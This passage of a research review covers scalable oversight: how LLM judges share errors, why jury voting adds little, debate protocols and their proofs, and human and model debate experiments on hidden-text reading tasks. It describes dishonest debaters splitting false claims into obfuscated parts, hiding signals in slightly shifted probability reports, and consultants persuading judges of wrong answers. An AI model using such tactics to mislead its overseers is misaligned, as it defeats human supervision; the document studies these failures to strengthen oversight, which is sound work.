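Adding a second judge helps only if it rejects wrong answers that the first one accepts. GPT-4.1 would have helped little against the Llama model, even though it and the Qwen judge used in training come from different companies.

Judges with different designs can also share errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The decision models were TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, and the language models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All five applied the same rubric criteria to essays, chatbot replies and other texts that people had already rated.

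The researchers took 84 of Jev's most confident errors (verdicts that disagreed with the human label), 12 from each of seven sets of texts. The three language models judged the same items, and 242 of their 252 verdicts (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. If the errors had been independent, about 50.3% would have done so, an estimate based on how often each language model gave the same wrong answer on other items with the same criterion and label. The language models repeated 86.5% of Decider's most confident errors, against an expected 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies still repeated 94.8% of Jev's errors and 79.8% of Decider's.

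Some of these "errors" may be defensible. Of the 72 confident Jev errors on texts with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The judges may also share an interpretation of the written criteria that differs from the raters' own conventions. Either way, a second judge will usually miss the first one's departures from human ratings because it will depart in the same way.

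Lukassen and colleagues found a similar overlap between decision models and language models when they tested for bias. Alterations that changed the verdicts of one kind of judge mostly changed the other's too, with a correlation of 0.95 across prompts.

### Requiring two checkers to agree

The checker example from the background section shows how much shared errors matter. In that example, 200 of 1,000 answers are correct, and the checker passes 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones.

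Suppose an answer must now pass two checkers with these same rates. If each checker passes an answer of a given kind with probability *p*, both pass it with probability

joint rate = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*),

where *r* is the correlation between their verdicts on answers of that kind. If the checkers err independently, *r* is 0 and the joint rate is *p*². If they always err on the same answers, *r* is 1 and the joint rate is *p*, the same as for one checker. At a correlation of 0.5, both checkers pass a wrong answer with probability 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09, or 5.5%.

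| Checkers | Correct answers passed, of 200 | Wrong answers passed, of 800 | Share of passed answers that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Two, correlation 0 | 162 | 8 | 95% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 171 | 44 | 80% |
| Two, correlation 1 | 180 | 80 | 69% |

Even a small correlation of 0.1 between the two checkers' errors nearly doubles the number of wrong answers they pass, from 8 to about 15. But at a correlation of 0.5, two checkers still pass little more than half as many wrong answers as one, so a second checker is often worth adding.

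The calculation assumes that the first checker's 10% error rate stays fixed. If the checker shares errors with the generator, that rate will be higher for this generator's answers. At 30%, a single checker would pass 240 wrong answers, and only 43% of the answers it passed would be correct.

### Juries of different models

Panels of judges usually decide by majority vote. If every judge were right more often than not and erred independently, the panel's accuracy would approach 100% as it grew. This result, known as the Condorcet jury theorem, is the main argument for using panels.

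Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested it with nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people supplied the correct label. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

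effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*),

where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise the number above about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, while independent voters with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. People disagreed on many of the items, so some of the judges' shared errors may be reasonable readings. But Kohli also found that the judges' votes counted for about as much as two independent votes when they chose the better of two model answers.

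The best single judge matched or beat the panel. It scored 71.8% on the main task, and on two related tasks it beat the panel by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. Giving more weight to the accurate judges closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voting, even when the weights came from the correct labels.

A panel can still be useful to someone who has no labels and so doesn't know which judge is best. On the main task, the nine judges averaged 67.5%, so the panel was 4.5 points better than a judge picked at random. This also explains why Verga and colleagues reported in 2024 that panels of small models outperform single judges. As Kohli points out, they compared panels with the average judge.

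Other tests of voting found little benefit. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tried every three-member jury that could be formed from their five best small judges, and voting added only 0.06 percentage points to an accuracy of about 89%. These judges had seen the reference answers, so there were fewer errors for a vote to correct. Rao and Callison-Burch's judges had no reference answers, but their juries still never clearly beat the most accurate single judge. Repeating one model is even less useful than mixing several. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within juries made up of copies of one Qwen3 model, though errors were still correlated when juries mixed model families.

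If doubtful cases can be set aside, requiring a unanimous verdict works better than taking a majority vote. Kohli's nine judges all agreed on 319 of the 1,000 items and were right on 90.9% of those, compared with 72.0% overall, though part of the difference is because unanimous items are easier. Nine independent judges would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

People who treat each vote as independent can also draw false conclusions about which AI system is better. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21, so together they provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. In up to 28% of comparisons between systems, a standard analysis found a statistically significant winner, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for shared errors.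 They recommend measuring the judges' accuracy and shared mistakes on a small set of examples with trusted labels, then using that set to choose a voting method for new answers.

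## The rules of debate and what has been proved about it

Adding judges helps little when they make the same mistakes. Debate takes a different approach and gives a second model a reason to look for the first one's errors. Irving and colleagues set out the game as follows:

1. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
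4. The judge reads the exchange and decides who said the most useful true things.
5. The winner gains exactly what the loser loses, so neither benefits from helping the other.

Suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. A full comparison of Alaska and Bali would cover beaches, seasons and much else, but the debate now depends on how long a passport takes, which the judge can look up.

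The debate stays short because it follows one line of argument. Each debater picks the point most likely to win, and refuting a single claim by the opponent is enough to win. If Alice switched her answer from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through, she would lose, because she would be conceding that Bali is better than Alaska.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder in this game than refuting a lie. If that is true, a model trained by debating copies of itself should learn to give honest answers, and developers could use its answers without holding a debate each time. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a given setting.

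### Versions of the game

Researchers test whether the opponent makes a difference by comparing debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. The results depend on how the consultant gets its answer. A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will score 50% if the experimenters assign a wrong answer half the time, but 80% if the consultant chooses its own answers and is right 80% of the time.

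In the original debate game, debaters pick their own answers and may pick the same one, so neither has to defend a lie. For their experiments, Irving and colleagues made one debater honest and the other a liar. If the honest debater can beat any liar, honesty is the best strategy, and a debater that is free to choose should learn to be honest.

Taking turns can give an advantage to whoever speaks last. Debaters can avoid this by writing their statements at the same time, each seeing only the earlier rounds, though this may make the game harder to learn. They can also hold every debate twice, reversing the order the second time, but this doubles the judge's reading.

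In some debates, one debater gives an answer and the other criticizes it instead of offering a rival answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. Alice writes the code, and Bob claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function's steps to show that the value is right. Bob disputes a step that relies on a library, a collection of ready-made code. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the live system runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle this by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

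### Debating about handwritten digits

The 2018 experiment used MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was an image classifier trained to recognise a digit from four or six of its bright pixels, chosen at random. The debaters saw the whole image. The honest debater argued for the correct digit and the liar for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing one bright pixel at a time. They could not fake a pixel, but the liar could choose misleading ones. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge then scored higher.

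In a harder version, the liar did not have to name a digit in advance and won if the judge's top choice among all ten digits was wrong.

| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater wins, lie not fixed | Honest debater wins, lie fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Making the liar commit to one digit helps the honest debater, who can then choose pixels that rule out that digit. The judge chooses between only two digits in each game, but the test is still demanding because the researchers played a separate game for each of the nine possible lies and counted the image as a win for the liar if any lie succeeded.

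The order of play mattered most with four pixels and no fixed lie, where the honest debater won 68.4% of games when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. With six pixels and a fixed lie, most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspect that the rules caused this, because an honest debater can reveal only bright pixels and so can't show that part of an 8 is missing.

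The debaters were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations per move, with full access to the judge. The experiment therefore shows that honesty has an advantage under nearly ideal play, but not that a model would learn to play this way or that the advantage carries over to arguments in words.

### What a limited judge can settle

Irving and colleagues also proved that debate with optimal play lets a polynomial-time judge settle any question in PSPACE. The judge in the proof is a program whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

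For example, a weak judge can use a debate to check a count of prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. She must say how many lie in each half of the range, and the judge checks that her two numbers add up to 26. At least one of them must be wrong, so her opponent, Bob, picks a wrong one, and Alice must split that half the same way. After at most seven splits, they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. For a range of a billion numbers, 30 splits are enough.

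More turns let the judge settle harder questions. With one statement, Alice wins if she can find an *x* that the judge accepts, which gives the class NP from the background section. With a reply from Bob, she wins only if

there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, the judge accepts (*x*, *y*).

Here *x* is Alice's statement and *y* is Bob's. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, the result is PSPACE.

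The theorem makes strong assumptions:

- Both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. In the prime example, Bob always knows which half Alice has miscounted.
- The judge never makes a mistake about the final claim. A person might reject a true statement because it conflicts with an earlier belief.
- The debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal. A debate about a coin toss is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.

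The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will find optimal play. Irving and colleagues describe a possible cycle in which both debaters become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to a debater that starts lying again. They also want the debaters to be about equally strong, since a much stronger one could tell lies that its opponent can't refute. Using two copies of one model achieves this, but the copies may miss the same errors.

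### Obfuscated arguments

Real debaters have limited computing power, and a dishonest one can exploit this. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano described the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a debater breaks a false claim into parts so that both sides know one part is false but neither can tell which.

For example, suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two unknown primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice divides her claim into two statements. She says that the number has no factor between 2 and some number *X*, and none between *X* and the number's square root. One of these statements is false, but Bob can't tell which without knowing roughly where the smaller factor lies. If he guesses, he is right half the time. Over ten such splits, he has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false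 part every time. If he picks wrong even once, he ends up disputing a true statement and loses.

In this case, Bob could show the judge the quick test. Often he has no such test and can only say that there is a mistake somewhere. The judge can't simply side with him, because a dishonest critic could say the same about a long argument that is correct. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this problem arose naturally in Barnes's experiments, in which people debated physics questions.

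### Protocols that limit the problem

One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) presents rules under which Bob names one step he considers wrong and the judge checks only that step. An honest debater needs little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and can win even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

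They extended this to questions on which people disagree. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of its methods. She must state the probability, such as 75%, that a person would agree that the study is clearly flawed. If Bob challenges her, the judge puts the question to human raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

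These rules work only if small errors in the individual judgements have little effect on the conclusion. An average of many yes-or-no answers meets this condition, but a conclusion that depends on whether the number of "yes" answers is odd does not, because changing one answer reverses it. A fixed number of judgements can also be very large. Even if shifting the probabilities of the judgements by one percentage point could shift the probability of the conclusion by at most one point, the constants in the published rules would require about 20 million judgements on the disputed step. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary, but the theorem doesn't show that a small number of judgements would be enough.

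The larger limitation is that Alice must write an argument that a person could check in full. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer with a short computation even when the argument that people can check is too long to write out. Splitting the argument into parts and examining only some of them avoids this but brings back the problem of obfuscation.

In prover-estimator debate, the 2025 proposal, Alice (the prover) still divides her claim into parts, but Bob (the estimator) now gives each part a probability of being true. Alice then picks a part and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues there. In the factoring example, Bob can express doubt about both halves without having to find the false one. Bob wins if nobody can find the flaw, because Alice doesn't know where the factor is either and so can't reliably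 show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can also win, but only with a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. To avoid accepting false claims, the protocol rejects some true ones because the prover can't find a stable argument for them. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. The researchers have since corrected the error.

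*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler rules for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into parts and says which are true. She loses if Bob shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the parts. Otherwise, Bob randomly picks a part to dispute, using probabilities calculated from the structure of her argument.

Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers qualify, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Checking one of the 66 at random finds an error at least about 26% of the time, and ten independent picks find one at least about 95% of the time. If she says that only 50 papers qualify, a single error could reverse the result, and a random pick might find it only 2% of the time. Bob can then object that her argument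 is too sensitive to a single error.

Debate saves more human judgements when the parts have parts of their own. With three levels of splitting into 99 parts, there are 970,299 claims at the bottom. If Bob has at least a one-in-four chance of picking a false part at each level, he follows the error to the bottom at least once in 64 debates on average. Running the debate 300 times would expose a false claim about 99% of the time and take 300 human judgements, one per debate.

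Under these rules, honesty is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best choice whatever the opponent does. In prover-estimator debate, Bob's winning strategy depends on how Alice plays, and the guarantee holds only on average across questions, whereas the new guarantee applies to every question. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable, though their results are purely mathematical. They also proved that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it treats human judgement as a black box, using people's answers without knowing how they reach them.

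All of these guarantees require at least one debater to argue for the truth. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, avoid this assumption by questioning a single model and repeatedly restoring it to a saved state. The model can't adjust its answers to fit the other questions because it has no memory of them. The method applies only when the result would still hold despite errors in a small share of the judgements. In a test that used a digit classifier in place of human judgement, the checker consulted the classifier about 76 times, while repeating the largest computation it checked would have required 67 million consultations.

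### A trial of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play prover-estimator debate on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover broke the claim that a given answer was correct into parts, the estimator assigned them probabilities, and the prover chose which part to pursue. Larger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, decided whether the claims were true.

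The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. The estimator learned from the squared difference between the probability it gave a claim and the claim's label, which was 1 if true and 0 if false. An estimator that always answers 50% gets an error of 0.25. Reinforcement learning rewarded the prover for exposing bad estimates and for breaking down claims in ways that led to correct answers.

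Neither model learned much in up to 100 rounds of training. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and its errors varied widely from round to round. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear improvement either. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter version, the parts had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

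Guan and Hou's trial shows that a reward based on the theory isn't enough to teach small models the game. Their evidence doesn't establish their broader conclusions that the protocol's incentives don't match what training teaches, and that the failures are not just a result of using small models. They list small models and shallow debates among the study's limitations, and a model that can't break a claim into relevant parts can't test a theory about skilled players. The estimator also learned from labels on individual claims instead of competing for the judge's verdict, so the experiment departed from the game in the theory. The researchers planned to compare the protocol with direct answers and ordinary debate but report no results for either. They also did not test whether the protocol prevents obfuscated arguments.

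### Learning from verdicts

Most theory about debate assumes that the debaters know how the judge will rule. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters that must learn this from verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers. The paper constructs problems that opposing debaters can never learn to solve, but that cooperating debaters learn to solve after a fixed number of mistakes. Competition can therefore be the wrong way to train a model, even if it works well for checking finished answers.

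Occasional errors by the judge can also cause many more mistakes by the debaters. In some specially constructed problems, debaters would make *d* mistakes with a perfect judge, but if the judge is wrong *k* times, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to *d* × *k*. When *d* is 10, each wrong verdict can cause on the order of ten mistakes. In ordinary learning from labels, by contrast, the learner's error rate can settle at about the rate of errors in the labels. It is unknown how common such problems are in practice.

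### What else a debate can communicate

A debate can end in the correct verdict and still influence the judge's views on other matters. A debater can often win with any of several arguments, and can choose the one that also gives the judge a particular impression of one of those matters. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) analysed this freedom mathematically in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, using the 2024 rules under which Alice states probabilities.

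Those rules tolerate small inaccuracies. If the true probability is 75%, Alice might report 75.1% to hint at one thing and 74.9% to hint at another, without affecting her chance of winning. Each report reveals very little, but the total amount revealed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Holland and colleagues propose checking whether a debater's reports lean in the same direction over several rounds. This check makes the judge's work harder and limits only the kind of signalling they studied, so a debater could still influence the judge by choosing which true facts to mention.

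## Debates in which the judge cannot see the evidence

To test debate with people and language models, researchers needed judges who knew less than the debaters, so they often hid a text from the judge. The texts usually come from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading test based mostly on science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Researchers favored its hard questions, which most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but everyone got right with unlimited time.

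In the usual design, two debaters read the story. One defends the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge sees only the question, the two answers, the arguments and short quotations from the story. A program marks each quotation that matches the text, so the judge knows which are genuine.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) gives an example from a story in which an alien ship has trapped some people. The question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is to deliver them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is to deliver them unharmed to bounty hunters. The debater with the wrong answer can quote the ship's worry that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and argue that this is typical of bounty hunters. The opponent can reply that the story never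 mentions bounty hunters. No quotation can prove that, but the judge can notice that the first debater never quotes a passage mentioning bounty hunters.

The hidden story represents anything an AI system might know that its supervisor doesn't. The design leaves out other advantages a model might have, such as better reasoning. The judge also starts with no opinion about the answer and can trust the verified quotations, but a scientific question might depend on thousands of papers, or on knowledge that a model can't quote. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) still used the design.

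### Written arguments for both answers

The earliest of these experiments used people as writers and judges, and let the judges see the story briefly. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 writers, who defended each answer in up to 500 characters with one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose an answer. On about half of the questions, both hurried and careful readers had found the wrong answer tempting. Workers got 68.0% of these questions right when they saw only the story, 73.3% when they also saw the quotations, and 71.7% when they saw the story, quotations and arguments.

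The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. In the two-turn study, other writers added a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers chose the 16 best judges from a trial group of 32 and gave them up to five minutes per judgement, with access to the story and the quotations. The judges answered 74.8% of questions correctly without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments and 72.2% after the rebuttals. These differences could be due to chance.

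Both experiments tested whether arguments help a reader who already has the quotations and some time to read the story. Later experiments hid the story completely and compared debate with consultancy, in which one adviser argues unopposed. Debate could do better than consultancy even if the debaters' arguments add nothing to the quotations.

### Debates between people

For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues recruited 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team, to act as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters and quote up to 250 from the story. Consultants had twice as much space and had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

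The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. The final score was

score = log₂(*p*) − 0.05 × *t*,

where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge continued. A judge who stopped at once with 50% would score −1. After three continuations, giving the correct answer 90% would score −0.30, while giving it 10% would score −3.47. The rule therefore encouraged judges to stop early and to avoid confident guesses.

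| Who argued | Judge's accuracy in debate | Judge's accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 84% (154 sessions) | 74% (96 sessions) |
| GPT-4 | 78% (87 sessions) | 80% (76 sessions) |

Debates between people were also shorter than consultancies, averaging 2.7 rounds instead of 4.0. The difference in accuracy is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy late in the project, when a somewhat different group of people was taking part.

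Human consultants arguing for a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Judges reached about 25 wrong verdicts in these consultancies. In half of those verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant, evidence that an opponent in a debate would have had a reason to quote.

With GPT-4, the small difference between debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance. The model was a poor liar as a consultant, and judges rejected 87% of the wrong answers it defended, but they accepted only 74% of its right answers. It was also a poor debater, and 35% of the quoted material in its debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. Michael and colleagues suggested that debate might start to help once models became better at arguing and deceiving.

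### Debates between language models

Three months later, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported a clear gain with models as debaters. Copies of GPT-4-Turbo debated for three rounds, writing at the same time, with up to 150 words per argument. Consultants had 300 words, so the judge read about the same amount in both conditions. The judges were language models and 21 people.

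| Judge | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% | 89%, from an earlier study |

Debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between a model judge with no help and one that could read the story. Human judges did just as well when they only read a debate as when they could question the debaters. They were also more likely to be right when they were more confident. Keeping only the verdicts in which they were at least 75% confident would have left 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

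The human results come from 953 judgements on just 47 questions, and the 60% baseline comes from a separate set of 24. The model judge's score for consultancy is also unusually low. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that this judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Combined with its 54% accuracy, that implies it accepted about 94% of right answers and 86% of wrong ones. Some of debate's lead over consultancy therefore came from the judge's tendency to accept whatever answer the consultant defended. Arnesen, Rein and Michael later trained a better-calibrated judge for debates on the same kind of questions, and still found debate more useful than consultancy.

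### Why more persuasive debaters helped

Khan and colleagues also tested how judges' accuracy changes as debaters get better at winning. They strengthened the debaters through best-of-*n* selection, without using the correct answers. A debater wrote several versions of each argument, often 16, and used the one that another model rated most likely to persuade the judge. The rating model was not shown the story.

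For some debaters, a critic also suggested improvements, but choosing among many versions worked better. Varying these methods across four language models produced 20 debaters of different strengths. The researchers ran a tournament in which each debater played four matches, arguing both sides of every question. From the results, they calculated Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. If two debaters have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the first should win with probability

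1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

A debater with a lead of 100 points should win 64% of the time.

Each debater then argued against a copy of itself on new questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. To explain this, the researchers gave each debater one rating for defending correct answers and another for defending wrong ones. The rating for correct answers was higher, and the difference grew as the debaters became more persuasive. In these debates, the difference determines how often the correct answer wins. The judge would be right 57% of the time with a difference of 50 points and 76% of the time with a difference of 200.

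Choosing the most persuasive version had the opposite effect in consultancy, where it helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with correct ones. Khan and colleagues suspect that the models' earlier training had already made them good at defending correct answers and bad at defending wrong ones, so the wrong side had more room to improve. In a debate, the opponent can rebut a misleading argument, but a judge who hears only the consultant may not notice what the consultant left out.

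In one version of the experiment, stronger debaters won more often but did not clearly make judges more accurate. That version, reported in *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023), used debaters based on Claude 2 that each wrote one argument without seeing the opponent's. Khan and colleagues warn that their own results may not carry over to models that try to deceive, because their models had been trained to be honest.

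### Arguments or quotations?

Because the judges start with almost no information, any relevant passage is likely to help them. Debate may therefore help mainly because the debaters find such passages, and their reasoning may add little.

Several of Khan and colleagues' own results support this objection. Model judges were more accurate when they saw only quotations than when they also saw arguments, because the arguments made wrong answers more persuasive. They were least accurate when they saw only arguments. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the honest debater had chosen poor evidence. Longer debates didn't help model judges, which did best after one or two rounds.

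Khan and colleagues ran a more direct test by letting the judge see everything the debaters saw. They used GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten sets of questions. On nine of the ten, debate was less accurate than the best method using a single model without debate. GPT-4 debaters also failed to help Claude 2, a weaker judge, on general-knowledge questions. These were early trials with models from 2023, and the debaters often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer. On very hard science questions, they seemed to know too little to argue well.

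Kenton's 2024 study at Google DeepMind, which the next section describes, also tested debate on questions with no hidden text. According to Michael's talk, the study found no benefit from debate on those questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when the judge has to revise an existing belief.

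Debate probably beat consultancy because the judges saw different passages. A consultant with a wrong answer can leave out the passage that refutes it, while an opponent in a debate will look for that passage and quote it. The amount of text the judges saw can't explain the result, because in Michael and colleagues' experiment they did better with human debaters, who revealed 3.5% of the story on average, than with human consultants, who revealed 5.8%.

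Debate therefore seems useful for searching a text when the judge can't trust whoever searches it. Neither Michael and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues compared it with a neutral search for passages relevant to both answers, which might have helped just as much. Their results also don't show that debate can help a judge follow reasoning too difficult for the judge alone.

### Consultants that must defend a wrong answer

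Another objection is that the experiments compared debate with an unrealistically bad adviser. Michael and colleagues made consultants defend a wrong answer half the time to represent a worst case, in which a model has learned to sound right even when it is wrong. An ordinary assistant gives the answer it thinks is best. In Khan and colleagues' study, a model that could read the story answered 92.5% of questions correctly, so a judge who accepted its answers would probably have done better than the people or models that judged debates. But accepting the model's answers works only if the model is honest, and debate is meant to supervise models that may not be.

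Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, proposed a stronger comparison that doesn't assume honesty:

1. The consultant chooses an answer and argues for it.
2. The judge estimates how likely the answer is to be right.
3. Training uses this estimate as the consultant's reward.
4. After training, the user accepts the consultant's choice without asking the judge.

Suppose a judge accepts the best argument for the correct answer 70% of the time and the best argument for the wrong one 60% of the time. In ordinary consultancy, where the consultant is assigned the correct answer half the time, the judge is right on 55% of such questions, the average of 70% and 40%. If the consultant could choose which answer to defend and was trained only to convince the judge, it would learn to choose the correct answer every time, but only because that answer is easier to defend in this example. It would choose the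 wrong answer every time if that were easier to defend.

Roger argues that open consultancy can also beat debate when judges are inconsistent. Suppose correct arguments are slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's impressions vary randomly by much more. If the difference between the averages is a fifth of the standard deviation, a judge who compares one argument for each side will be right only 56% of the time. A consultant trained on many verdicts could learn which side is more convincing on average and always choose it. An open consultant can also work through a problem before choosing an answer, whereas a debater with an assigned answer may find that its reasoning supports the other side. Roger gave a 70% probability that a trained open consultant would beat both ordinary consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

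A researcher who had worked on the earlier experiments defended the 50/50 rule in a reply. The researcher argued that when a model is usually right, judges can score well just by agreeing with it, which makes it hard to measure what any method of supervision adds. Debaters could choose their answers too, the researcher said, so open consultancy should be compared with an open form of debate. Roger accepted that ordinary consultancy is useful for finding out whether debate works, but wanted debate compared with a stronger alternative when deciding whether to use it.

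Khan questioned Roger's assumption that correct answers are easier to defend when nobody argues back. A non-expert might accept a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and an equally plausible one that it is irrational, but a judge in a debate has to choose between them. In Michael and colleagues' human consultancies, judges were much more likely to believe a consultant with a correct answer than one with a wrong answer. This supports Roger's assumption on average but doesn't show that it holds for every question, and open consultancy would fail on the questions where it doesn't. Roger agreed that debate would probably work better with very capable models, but thought that only experiments could show when the difference begins to matter.

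## Debates in which a weaker AI judge sees the whole problem

Debate is good at finding the right passages for a judge who can't see the story. But people who supervise capable AI systems often have all the facts and lack the ability to use them. For example, a manager can open every file of a program an AI wrote and still miss the bug. To imitate this situation, researchers use a weaker model as the judge and show it everything the debaters can see.

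Debate is harder to justify when the judge can see the whole problem. The debaters have no missing text to show the judge, so they can help only if their arguments improve its reasoning. The judge can also try to solve the problem alone, so debate is worthwhile only if it produces better results than that.

### Nine tasks and four judges

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Three tasks hid an article from the judge. The other six, in which the judge saw the whole problem, covered grade-school mathematics, formal logic, common misconceptions, college-level knowledge, very hard science questions and questions about images.

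Each question had two possible answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters for three rounds, picking the most persuasive of four drafts each time. In consultancy, it argued for the correct answer in one session and for the wrong answer in another.

Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy across all the tasks. But consultants who must defend wrong answers are easy to beat, so comparing debate with a judge that answers alone is a stricter test. On the five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, the result depended on the judge:

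| Judge | Debate compared with the judge answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Less accurate |

Kenton and colleagues think Gemma 7B was too weak to learn much from the debates. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged copies of itself, so it was no weaker than the debaters. The other two judges are the best guide to scalable oversight, and they gained little or nothing from debate.

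When the article was hidden, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with a debate than without one. All four judges did best when they could read the article.

Extra debate rounds and choosing among several drafts made no clear difference. Asking the judge to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict tended to lower accuracy or have no clear effect, perhaps because weak judges then relied on their own reasoning instead of the debaters' better reasoning. Stronger debaters made judges more accurate when the article was hidden from them, but mattered less when the judge could see everything. The researchers suspect that the judges' training had prepared them to answer questions rather than judge debates, so training them to judge might help.

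### Letting the adviser choose its answer

The same study compared open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend, with a version of debate in which one debater defends the answer it would have chosen and the other must oppose it. The researchers reused the existing transcripts in which the assigned answer matched the model's own choice.

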